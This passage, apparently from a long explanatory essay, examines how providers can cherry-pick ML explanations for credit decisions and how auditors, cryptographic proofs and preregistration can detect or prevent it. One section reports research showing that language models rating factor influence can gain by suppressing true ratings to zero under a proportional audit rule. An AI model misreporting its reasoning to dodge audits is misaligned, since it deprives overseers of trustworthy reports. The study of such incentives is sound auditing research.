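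Using one seed throughout is sensible and no sign of selection. But as with SHAP, a reader who knows the seed still can't tell whether there were other runs, or which features a developer examined and left out of its report. A developer can also be selective with a single dictionary. In one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries for Pythia, a quarter of the descriptions, covering about 8,000 features, scored above 0.8 out of 1 for how well they predicted a feature's activations. A developer could pick 20 convincing features from these for a safety report.

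## What an auditor can detect

How much selective reporting an auditor can detect depends on what the provider hands over. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a counterfactual pipeline. With full procedural access, an auditor gets the code, data, models, methods, settings, seeds and ranking rule. With partial access, she lacks at least one of these, often the model or a seed. With explanations only, she has just the letters, for instance because refused applicants have pooled theirs or sent them to a journalist.

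| Access | What the auditor can check | What she can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | Whether the stated runs produce the reported explanation and rank it first | Runs the provider left out, or a ranking rule it chose afterwards |
| Part of the procedure | How common such an explanation is among runs she makes herself | That a difference comes from the missing part |
| Explanations only | Whether the explanations contradict one another or a known fact about the model | Almost any selection |

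Even at the first level, only the provider knows what else it tried.

### Two audits with full access

Hinns and colleagues illustrate full access with real runs on the Adult census data. Bob trains one random forest with a fixed seed and runs DiCE's random method with ten seeds, which gives him ten candidate explanations per person. He doesn't want to report any explanation that changes sex, marital status or family relationship.

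In the first audit, Bob states that he always reports the candidate closest to the person. The auditor reruns the ten seeds for the first ten people in the test set, recomputes the distances and finds that Bob sometimes reported a more distant candidate. Candidates rarely tie on distance, so the auditor can nearly always tell from the distances when Bob didn't report the closest one.

In the second audit, Bob says he prefers the candidate that changes the fewest features, but his real rule treats any candidate that changes a banned feature as though it changed every feature. For the same ten people, each explanation he reports changes as few features as any of that person's ten candidates, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. When she extends the audit to the first 100 people, she finds eight for whom another candidate changed fewer features. Bob used the hidden rule throughout, but candidates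 often tie for the fewest changes, and he can then choose one that avoids the banned features without a worse score.

If 8% of cases reveal the hidden rule, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of missing it. She needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one that reveals it. That number is rough because the 8% comes from eight cases in 100, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. She would need 74 cases at the low end and 19 at the high end. The 100 people were also the first in the test set, not a random sample. Still, 36 cases with ten seeds each take only 360 runs, and she could need fewer cases if she chose people for whom sex or marital status was likely to matter.

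She could also have caught Bob sooner by checking how he broke ties as well as his scores. Hinns and colleagues say a full specification includes a rule for breaking ties. If Bob had declared that the first candidate found wins a tie, every tie he settled differently to keep sex out of an explanation would have exposed him. A more careful provider would leave the tie-break unstated and avoid the banned features only when a tie allowed it. It would then never report a worse score than it should, so no number of cases would expose it.

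Both audits depend on Bob disclosing all ten seeds. If he had disclosed only the seed he used for each person, the auditor would have had nothing to rank each explanation against. Using a different seed for each person would look odd, though. With one common seed, Bob could no longer pick the best of ten explanations for each person and could choose only among ten complete sets.

A failed check doesn't prove intent either. The published DiCE code shows that two runs with the same seed setting can differ if the software leaves one of its random generators unseeded. The auditor should therefore ask the provider to reproduce its own result before making an accusation.

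### Why selection is easier to prove than to rule out

The auditor can show that Bob broke his stated rule by finding one explanation that his stated models and methods produce and that ranks above the one he sent. She can stop as soon as she finds one, but she has to check every explanation those models and methods produce to show that none ranks higher.

An auditor can check ten declared seeds in ten runs. If Bob withholds the seed and his software accepts any 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and trying them all at ten seconds per run would take one machine about 1,400 years. The practical obstacle is the size of the set of possible explanations, which is normally finite because, as Hinns and colleagues note, computers store numbers with finite precision. Their comparison of this task to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general, therefore goes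 too far.

Exact solvers partly solve this problem for tree ensembles, because they can prove, without trying every seed, that no closer counterfactual exists. But an honest provider that used DiCE would often fail this test, because DiCE doesn't search for the closest counterfactual. If a solver finds a closer one, the auditor learns that the provider could have sent a better explanation, but can't conclude that the provider had one and withheld it.

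An auditor who can't search the whole space can still sample from it. Hinns and colleagues tried to detect a ban on changing sensitive features from average quality scores: the number of features changed, the distance between the original and altered person, and how realistic the altered person looked. Changing the random seed often moved these averages as much as the ban did, and in a quarter of the paired runs the ban improved the average number of features changed. They conclude that such scores are of little use for detection.

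These scores don't record which features changed, but an auditor who suspects that a lender is hiding the role of sex could count those changes. Suppose that in her own runs 30% of applicants get an explanation that changes sex, marital status or family relationship, but none of the lender's 20 letters mentions any of them. If the letters came from ordinary runs, the chance of this would be 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. The count would expose an undisclosed ban on changing these features as well as selection between seeds. The lender could reply that it imposed the ban to give applicants usable advice, but it would have to explain why it hadn't said so. Hinns and colleagues didn't test this approach, and the auditor would need enough access to run both the model and the explanation method.

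### What the explanations alone can show

Hinns and colleagues give two formal results for the lowest level of access. The first is that nobody can detect cherry-picking if the models, methods and ranking rule are all unrestricted. This follows almost directly from the definitions. If any procedure counts as an explanation method, then every conceivable explanation is returned by some method. One method, for example, returns "€10,000 more income" for every model and applicant. If any ranking rule is also allowed, some rule puts the reported explanation first, so nothing the auditor sees can be evidence of cherry-picking.

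This result depends on leaving the ranking rule open. If the auditor knew that explanations were ranked by distance, some admissible explanation would involve an income rise of one cent, and she would have to conclude that almost every real provider had cherry-picked. In practice, lenders use a handful of known methods, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds.

The second result concerns lenders that use simple models. Retail banks have long relied on linear scorecards, which add up points for each feature. Such models can't produce every pattern of decisions, so an auditor might be able to tell from a set of explanations that no model of the stated kind could have produced them.

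Two letters can be enough. One tells a woman with an income of €40,000 that the bank would have accepted her as a man. The other tells a man with an income of €60,000 that it would have accepted him as a woman. Together they describe four people:

| | Income €40,000 | Income €60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Refused | Accepted |
| Man | Accepted | Refused |

In a linear model, the scores of the two accepted people must add up to the same total as those of the two refused people, because each pair contains one woman, one man, one income of €40,000 and one of €60,000. But both accepted scores must reach the pass mark and both refused scores must fall below it, so the totals can't be equal and no linear model fits both letters. This pattern, in which exactly one of two conditions must hold, is called exclusive or (XOR), and Hinns and colleagues use it as their example.

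Hinns and colleagues base their general statement on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of points that models in the class can label as accepted or refused in every possible combination. They argue that a report is inconsistent if its pattern would require a class with a higher VC dimension than the stated one.

As stated, this fails because the condition can never apply. No consistent pattern requires a VC dimension above 0, since a class containing only the function that produces the pattern fits it perfectly. For example, a class containing only the XOR function fits the XOR pattern, but its VC dimension is 0 because a single function can't label even one point in both ways. A high VC dimension also doesn't guarantee a fit. Linear models with ten features have a VC dimension of 11, but they can't fit the two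 letters if the other eight features stay the same.

The auditor should test whether any single permitted model fits all the lender's letters to refused applicants. For linear models, each letter supplies two conditions, that the model refuses the applicant and that it approves the altered version. Standard software can quickly determine whether any set of weights satisfies all the conditions. If none does, the lender misdescribed its model, invented an explanation or used different models for different applicants. The test can't detect a lender that selected among true explanations of one permitted model, because that model fits all of them.

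### Editing a model and choosing one

Chou and colleagues ask what access would let an auditor detect that a provider edited a trained model's parameters, or that it trained many models in ordinary ways and kept the one it liked. Each row of their table adds to the access in the row above.

| The auditor receives | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes, because the documents can describe the edit vaguely | Passes, because the provider can present the search as routine |
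| Also the right to query the model | Passes, because answers don't reveal edited parameters | Passes, because the model answers consistently |
| Also the training data and code | Caught, because the code leads to the unedited model | Passes, because the code really does produce this model |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught, because the model must come from the registered search |

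Chou and colleagues reached these verdicts by argument, without testing auditors. They assume that providers fear penalties for outright lies and so won't hand over false code or outputs. The last verdict also depends on how much freedom the plan leaves.

Their experiments do support the second row for edited models. Using tree models on data about credit applicants, defendants and census respondents, they adjusted the parameters until one chosen person's decision flipped. They could do this for everyone in the validation data except one person in the Adult census data. The edits did not change the predictions for anyone else in the training or validation data, except any people the model treated identically to the chosen person, and they kept the model's Brier score within 1% of the best. An auditor who queried the model about those other people would get the same answers as from the unedited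 model. Answers about new applicants could differ, but she would have no unedited model to compare them with.

A less cautious provider might falsify its answers to the auditor's queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers fairness audits in which the auditor hides canaries, queries whose correct answers she already knows, among her other queries. A small set of canaries gives little protection if the provider alters only a few answers. For example, if it alters 20 of 1,000 answers at random, the chance that it alters at least one canary's answer is 18% with ten canaries and 88% with a hundred.

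Canaries could catch invented explanations in the same way if the auditor could compute the right explanation herself. To catch a provider that ran its software several times and sent one of the genuine results, she would also need to know which run's result it should have sent.

### Comparing a report with its alternatives

Sharma and colleagues propose that a reviewer with the raw data repeat the search that a dishonest analyst might have made. The reviewer runs software that builds many plausible models, computes the explanation for each and plots the results as a histogram. A reported value far in the tail, or beyond it, is consistent with selective reporting. For the heart disease data, Sharma and colleagues plot how the SHAP value of height changes with height in each model, so a reader can see how unusual a reported negative effect would be.

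The histogram's reliability depends on the set of models used to build it, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge may not be representative. Suppose that height has a negative effect in 2% of tree-based models and 30% of linear ones. If nine-tenths of the reviewer's models are tree-based, 4.8% of the histogram is negative and a reported negative effect looks suspicious. If half are tree-based, the share is 16% and the same result no longer does. The reviewer's choice of models is therefore also a degree of freedom, and a provider accused on the basis of the histogram can challenge it.

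A single comparison also misses many offenders. If a reviewer flags the most favourable 5% of values, she will wrongly flag one honest provider in 20. A provider that reports the best of ten random runs will be flagged only 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one that knows the threshold can avoid being flagged by choosing a slightly less favourable value.

Selective reporting is much easier to detect when it is repeated. The best of ten normally distributed runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations from the mean. If a lender reports the best of ten runs for each of 20 applicants, the average of its 20 reports will lie nearly seven standard errors from the value expected without selection. An auditor who can run the lender's pipeline therefore has a good chance of catching it if it picks a new seed for each letter. She is much less likely to catch an analyst who publishes one model, because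 she has only one value to compare.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest comparing the analyst's pipeline with accepted practice in the field, by drawing each as a graph of steps and counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. This could reveal unusual steps, but a careful analyst selects among standard ones. Common practice also isn't always good, and it is difficult to extract a pipeline correctly from code or a paper.

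### Fairwashing

Researchers have spent longer studying how to detect fairwashing, a related practice in which a provider offers an explanation that makes its model's decisions look fairer than they are. A provider can explain many decisions at once with a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree that is trained to imitate the original model. Many surrogates imitate it about equally well, so the provider can choose one that makes the decisions look fairer.

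*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) measures unfairness by the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. A smaller gap in the surrogate doesn't prove dishonesty, as the invented figures below show for two groups of equal size, A and B.

| | Acceptance rate (A, B) | Gap | Share of the bank's accepted applicants it accepts (A, B) | Share of the bank's refused applicants it accepts (A, B) | Agreement with the bank's model |
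|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 60%, 40% | 20 points | | | |
| Honest surrogate | 58%, 42% | 16 points | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 90% |
| Fairwashed surrogate | 50%, 50% | 0 points | 80%, 95% | 5%, 20% | 86% |

The honest surrogate errs equally often for both groups, yet it understates the gap by four points. Such a surrogate understates the gap by a share equal to 1 + *F* − *T*, where *T* is the share of accepted applicants that it also accepts and *F* is the share of refused applicants that it wrongly accepts. Here that share is 1 + 0.1 − 0.9, or a fifth. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the underlying model is unfair. A perfect surrogate would be an exception, as would one whose errors in the two groups happened to offset each other, but an auditor can't count on either.

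Agreement with the bank's model is a poor test too, since the fairwashed surrogate scores only four points lower. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that agreement alone was not an effective measure of how far a provider could fairwash. Fairwashed surrogates still agreed closely with the original model on groups of people whose data had not been used to build them, and they even agreed closely with other complicated models. Testing a surrogate on new applicants therefore won't reliably reveal fairwashing.

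The table does contain a clue, because the provider can close the gap only by making the surrogate too strict with group A and too lenient with group B, so its error rates differ between the groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues' test, FRAUD-Detect, combines these differences into one number, which is 0 if both groups have the same error rates, and flags any surrogate whose number is above a threshold. The test needs only the two models' decisions for a set of people and each person's group. In one experiment with the COMPAS data on defendants, halving the gap that a decision tree displayed roughly quadrupled the number.

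The threshold determines how much unfairness a provider that knows about the test can hide. One model trained on COMPAS had a gap of 21.4 points. At a threshold of 0.2, a provider could present a surrogate with no gap and still pass. At 0.1, the surrogate needed a gap of at least 10.7 points to pass, so the provider could still hide half of the unfairness. A lower threshold lets a provider hide less, but surrogates built honestly also have somewhat different error rates for different groups, so an auditor who sets the threshold too low will falsely accuse the providers who built them.

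### Checking explanations against nearby decisions

If applicants pool their letters, they can at least check whether each explanation agrees with the decisions about similar people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many letters this takes. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that holds within a region around the applicant. If a lender tells an applicant that anyone like her with an income below €35,000 is refused, the auditor looks for other people in that region and counts how many decisions break the rule. The auditor then estimates the share of applicants whose rule fails too often.

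Small regions are hard to audit. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of all applicants, the auditor needs a number of letters roughly proportional to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with fewer letters, there are models and explanations for which any auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate. If a letter's region covers one applicant in 10,000, an auditor with 5,000 letters will more often than not find no other applicant in that region.

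The regions can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three nested spheres, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of the kind they consider either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of features. That limit is about one point in 1.6 million with 14 features and one in 69 trillion with 30. Real credit data don't have this structure, and they think explanations for small tables can be both useful and checkable, but they are much more pessimistic about images.

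Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's limit applies to auditors who see only a random sample of real cases. An auditor who can query the model can invent as many applicants as she likes inside the region an explanation covers, which is an argument for giving auditors at least query access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call for a third-party auditor with access to the model, and expect companies to resist publishing models they regard as valuable property. Their analysis excludes SHAP because a SHAP explanation doesn't come with a region or rule to check in this way.

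An explanation that passed the check could still have been selected, because a LIME explanation from a favourable seed can describe the neighbourhood as accurately as one from any other seed. It also might not be useful, since *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that many explanations carry no information that a recipient can act on, even if the provider is honest and the software computes them perfectly.

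### Which reasons to check

An auditor with a limited budget might concentrate on the reasons that the provider calls important, which can reward the provider for leaving reasons out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with language models that answer a question and then rate the influence of each factor in it from 0 to 1. To check a rating, the auditor replaces the factor several times, three by default, and records how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that frequency.

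If replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, its truthful rating is 0.5. An auditor who checks that rating with three replacements can't see the answer change exactly 1.5 times, so even a truthful rating incurs an average penalty of 0.083. If she divides her checks in proportion to the ratings, she never checks a factor rated 0 and it incurs no penalty, so the best strategy is to rate every factor like this 0 instead of 0.5.

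Zhang and colleagues computed a model's best strategy for 4,000 cases from four sets of test questions. When the auditor assigned checks in proportion to the model's ratings, the best strategy suppressed the ratings of 36.9% of factors to 0. When the auditor assigned checks without regard to the ratings, the best strategy was truthful for every factor. With the same total number of checks, assigning 10% without regard to the ratings and the rest in proportion to them made about 98% of the ratings truthful. Giving the model a bonus for each important factor it reported worked badly, because the model could then gain by exaggerating irrelevant factors.

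Choosing 10% of checks without regard to the ratings isn't always enough to discourage suppression. If every factor has a true influence of 0.5, truthful ratings incur a penalty of 0.083 on every check. Rating everything 0 incurs a penalty of 0.333 per check (0.25 for the error and 0.083 for noise), but only on the share that ignores the ratings. Suppression therefore gives a lower total penalty until that share reaches 25%. With ten replacements per check instead of three, 9% is enough, because the noise is smaller. The 10% share worked in the experiments presumably because most factors had either a strong effect or almost none. At an influence of exactly 0 or 1, there is no noise and so no reason to suppress. The hiring question Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem therefore doesn't demonstrate it, because its influences are all 0 or 1.

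The proof compares only truth-telling and suppressing everything, though numerical tests of partial distortions supported the same conclusion. Language models followed the incentive almost every time when given the expected reward of each option, but much less often when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule.

If a regulator investigates only the reasons given in refusal letters, a lender can avoid having to defend the role of sex or marital status by never mentioning them, and its lawyers are likely to realize this. The regulator could spend part of its budget testing factors that the letters leave out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could devote more of this testing to factors that are known to be critical to safety or that past reports have tended to understate.

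### The access that the law gives

The law usually gives a refused applicant the lowest level of access. US Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and governs the refusal notices described earlier, lets the lender identify its principal reasons using either of the two comparisons in the official commentary or any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender need not say in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short. Applicants would learn little by comparing notices, because two explanations that disagree about the direction of an effect can produce the same wording. Government examiners can see more. In 2025, examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were still checking how lenders chose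 their reasons.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

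That last point describes a counterfactual explanation, and the Court did not say which of the many possible ones a company should give. A lender could therefore meet the standard with whichever of several true statements it selected. The judgment's treatment of trade secrets is more useful to auditors. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority can thus get partial or even full access when the applicant has only a letter.

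Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring, hiring and university admission. It applies when a decision based on one of these systems has legal or similarly significant effects and EU law doesn't already provide this right. The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, so that date may have changed.

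Article 74 of the Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system if other ways of checking it have proved insufficient. According to Chou and colleagues, code and training data would expose an edited model but not a selected one. To detect selection, an authority would also need a record of the runs the provider discarded, and neither Article 86, Regulation B nor the judgment expressly requires a provider to keep one.

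## Fixing the procedure before the result is known

Chou and colleagues expected that only a plan registered in advance would expose a selected model. Suppose a lender settles every choice in its pipeline on 1 January and uses the same procedure for everyone who applies after that. None of those choices can depend on the explanation of an application that arrives in March, because that explanation didn't exist when the lender made them. The applicant gets the result of a single run, not one chosen from several.

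The lender has to fix the procedure before it has the applicant's data. If it waits until she has applied, it can, before she asks for an explanation, compute every one it might want to send.

The lender can still pick a procedure that suits it on average, but it gains less than it would by picking one for each applicant. Suppose the weight that SHAP gives gender varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.02 for any one applicant. Part of that variation, with a standard deviation of 0.01, is common to all applicants, because some settings lower the weight for everybody. A lender that picks the best of ten settings separately for each applicant lowers the weight by about 0.031 on average (1.54 standard deviations). If it must pick one setting for everybody, it can exploit only the common part and lowers the weight by about 0.015.

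### A specification for loan refusals

The table gives an invented specification for a lender that sends counterfactual explanations. The lender publishes the specification before the first application arrives. The fingerprint in the first row is a short code computed from the model's file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Item | Entry | What the lender can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
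| Model | The file with the published fingerprint | Retrain or swap the model to get another explanation |
| Method | DiCE's random method, in a named version, asked for 20 candidates | Switch to another algorithm, or to a version that searches differently |
| Permitted changes | Any feature, but age may only rise | Ban changes to gender after seeing them in the results |
| Reference data | The 2025 applicants set the scale of each feature | Rescale the distances to change which candidate is closest |
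| Ranking | Fewest changed features, then shortest distance, then first found | Pick a convenient rule afterwards, or settle ties case by case |
| Seed | One per application, set jointly with the applicant | Rerun the software until it gives a convenient answer |
| Budget | 14,000 altered records, however long they take | Stop at a convenient answer, or search past an inconvenient one |
| Failures | A crashed run restarts with the same seed, and the letter admits it if the search finds nothing | Call an unwelcome run a failure and repeat it |
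| Amendments | Apply only to applications received after publication | Change the rules for somebody whose result it has seen |

A lender that fixes every setting but one can still have many results to choose from. Even with the seed fixed, changing the number of altered copies from 1,000 to 1,001 changes the random draws. If the lender may choose any number from 1,000 to 1,058, it has up to 59 results to pick from, as many as it would get from 59 seeds.

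The specification also has to produce the same answer on the auditor's computer. Hinns and colleagues ask developers of explanation software to give users full control of the seeds and to remove hidden sources of randomness. Computer arithmetic is one such source. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) note that XGBoost can give different results on different hardware because of rounding. They wrote a version with fixed rounding whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's.

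### Who sets the seed

A lender with a tree-based model may not need a seed for its attributions. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) uses an exact version of SHAP for such models because anyone who runs it on the same data gets the same values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) aims for provable bounds on exact Shapley values for neural networks. If a method needs random draws, someone has to choose the seed.

If the lender chooses one seed in advance for all applicants, it can't tailor the seed to each one. But in SHAP the seed may determine which background rows the software draws, and those rows are then used for every applicant. The lender could try many seeds on past applicants and commit to one whose 100 rows consistently give gender a low weight.

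Hinns and colleagues suggest using a policy, such as a list of seeds declared in advance, to take the choice away from the provider. A regulator might require each applicant's seed to equal her application number. The lender would then know the seed before running anything, which does no harm if everything else is fixed. But if the lender assigns the application numbers, it can try several for each applicant before choosing one.

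The third option is for both sides to contribute to the seed. Suppose seeds run from 0 to 99. The lender picks 37 and publishes a commitment, a cryptographic record that binds it to 37 without revealing the number. The applicant then sends 85. The two numbers add up to 122, which wraps around to give a seed of 22. Because the lender commits before seeing the applicant's number, it can't know the seed when it picks, and it can't later claim to have picked whichever number gives the seed it prefers. If either side picks at random and independently of the other, every seed is equally likely.

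The lender still sees the result first, so it could blame a technical fault and ask the applicant for another number to use as the seed. If half of all seeds produce an explanation that suits the lender, one such excuse raises its chance of getting one from 50% to 75%. The specification therefore needs a rule for failures. Few applicants will want to send random numbers, so a regulator could send them instead, or the lender could use the result of a public lottery drawn after the application arrives.

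### Proving that the lender followed the procedure

An applicant who helped set the seed still can't check that the lender used it, because the lender keeps its model secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, solve this for LIME with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. Their system works as follows:

1. The lender publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a random number. The type of model is public, and LIME's settings are either public or committed.
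2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own.
3. The lender adds the two numbers and feeds the total into a hash function, a formula whose outputs look random. These outputs determine the artificial applicants that LIME needs.
4. The lender runs the model on the real and artificial applicants, fits LIME's formula, and reports the decision and the most important features.
5. It also sends a proof that it used the committed weights and number, that the artificial applicants came from the hash function, and that the model's outputs and the fit are correct.
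6. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The proof doesn't have to repeat every calculation. LIME's fit minimises an error score, and for this kind of fit the lender can also compute a floor that no fit can score below. If the lender's fit scores 0.1203 and the floor is 0.1201, its score is within 0.0002 of the best possible. Checking those two numbers takes much less computation than redoing the search inside the proof.

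Yadav and colleagues tested the system on census records and two sets of credit data, with 14 to 23 features. For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce, 0.12 seconds to check and 13 KB to store. For random forests of five or six trees, the corresponding figures for one version of LIME were 2 minutes, 0.14 seconds and 16 KB. A variant that first looks for a nearby point with the opposite decision took about 5 minutes for neural networks and 8.5 for forests. The tests ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. A bank could produce a proof for every refusal with models this small, but credit models are often much larger, with 100 trees or more.

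The timed runs used only 300 artificial applicants each. LIME users often draw 5,000, which makes the random error about four times smaller. An applicant with a valid proof knows that the lender didn't pick the sample, but a sample of 300 may still be a poor one. If proving time grew in proportion to the sample, a proof for 5,000 artificial applicants would take up to 25 minutes.

ExpProof also can't show how the lender chose the settings it committed to or how it trained the model. A lender could test a narrow and a wide kernel on thousands of past applicants before committing to the one it preferred, and its proofs would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could train a biased model to produce harmless explanations, and say that preventing this requires a proof of training.

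Melissaris and colleagues, two of whom work at JPMorgan, provide such a proof for XGBoost. The lender commits to its data and its finished model, then proves that the stated training procedure produces that model from that data. The proof checks that each split in the finished trees was the best available, which takes less computation than growing the trees again. A lender that edited its model by hand could not produce a valid proof. But the proof would be just as valid for the 200th model the lender trained as for the first, because it does not cover the other models. *ZK-Value* (2026) applies the same kind of cryptography to a related calculation, which scores how much each training record is worth to a model. It also starts from committed data and does not cover earlier trials.

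### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have long tried to limit selective reporting by recording a study's main outcome and analysis in a public register in advance. This practice, called preregistration, seems to have changed what they report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published later had been registered, and 2 (8%) found such a benefit.

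Anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a switch to tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. They also mention that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later treatments may have been less promising. Many of the later trials were also registered late. By their list, 18 of the 25 had received funding before the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

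Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the trial researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

The evidence from psychology is mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect of 0.16, measured as a correlation, in preregistered studies. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 0.36 in studies without preregistration. It also cites a study by Scheel and co-workers in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. In a registered report, a stricter form of preregistration, a journal reviews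 the plan before the researchers collect any data and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

But when van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 ordinary preregistered studies with similar studies that weren't preregistered, the share of positive results was almost the same (69% and 68%). Average effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, at 0.29 compared with 0.36, but chance could explain the difference. One reason for the contrast with Scheel's result is that registered reports also stop journals from favouring positive findings. Another may be that researchers who preregister voluntarily were already more careful than most. Either way, filing a plan that nobody reviews may not change a lender's behaviour much.

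Researchers also often depart from their plans without saying so. *Discrepancy review* cites meta-analyses of more than 6,000 publications, mostly in medicine, which estimate that 29–37% of registered studies have at least one discrepancy in a main outcome and 50–75% have at least one in a secondary outcome. *Comparing dream to reality* compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. All but two deviated, and only one disclosed every deviation. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, four papers, or 28% of the sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed all changes.

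A deviation isn't necessarily misconduct. *Comparing dream to reality* argues that following a flawed plan to the letter would be bad statistical judgement, and that even with the plan, readers struggle to tell what the researchers had decided in advance. A trial's plan is prose that somebody has to interpret, whereas a lender can register a program with its settings, and an auditor can rerun it and compare the output with the letter. Undisclosed deviations should therefore be much easier to find in lending than in medicine, though nobody has yet tested this on a working lender.

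### Cheap runs before registration

Preregistration is a weaker safeguard when it is easy to try many versions of a procedure before registering one. A lender can quickly try 50 versions of its explanation software, whereas a psychologist who wants to try 50 versions of an experiment has to pay for 50 groups of participants. The same problem arises in experiments that use language models as subjects. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, quotes an objection by Horton and co-workers, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds.

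Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many variations a researcher can try. To show how many options there are, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown, as people's do. The test covered nine models and varied the instructions, the questions and other details, giving 2,430 combinations. On a scale where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have reported a strong effect, no effect or a reversed effect by choosing among the combinations.

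Researchers using Vaccaro's registration form give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on computing and retries, and the rules for excluding answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This last item addresses the objection directly, but it relies on an honest answer. A lender that lies about its trials risks being exposed by an employee or a server log, but an outsider who sees only the form can't detect the lie.

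A better approach is to register the procedure before the model that will produce the result is released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this for studies that use a language model to label data. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and then run it once on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because nobody has access to that model before registration, researchers can't tune their prompts to it.

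Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions whose true answers they knew. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and the other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories (about half the time). They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, with 100 items each. They counted a result as a successful hack if it was at least three percentage points above the true value, then checked whether the same combination also succeeded on the next model. The table also shows the success rate across all valid results.

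| Question | Successful hacks among all valid results | Hacks that also worked on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews written by AI | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Day with fewer calories | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The protocol would therefore have stopped about 74% and 73% of the hacks. For the food diaries, a combination chosen because it had worked on one model did hardly better on the next model than one picked at random, so the search gave the researcher almost no advantage. For the reviews, choosing a combination that had worked before roughly doubled the chance of success, so some of what the search found was common to successive models.

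Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering would not have helped much, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack.

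A lender could likewise register its explanation procedure before it trains next year's credit model. It could then learn little about the new model's quirks from trials on the current one. The jointly set seed works in the same way, since the lender can't discover by private testing a number that the applicant hasn't sent yet. But a reference group or kernel width that favours the lender under every model it trains would carry over, much as some of the prompts did for the reviews, and registration can't remove that advantage as long as the lender picks the setting.

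The lender could also register 50 different procedures privately and later reveal the one that turned out best. Thomas and colleagues note that the AsPredicted register blocks near-duplicate entries and that the OSF register makes every entry public after a set period. A financial regulator could go further and accept only one active specification for each loan product.

### Standards for a whole sector

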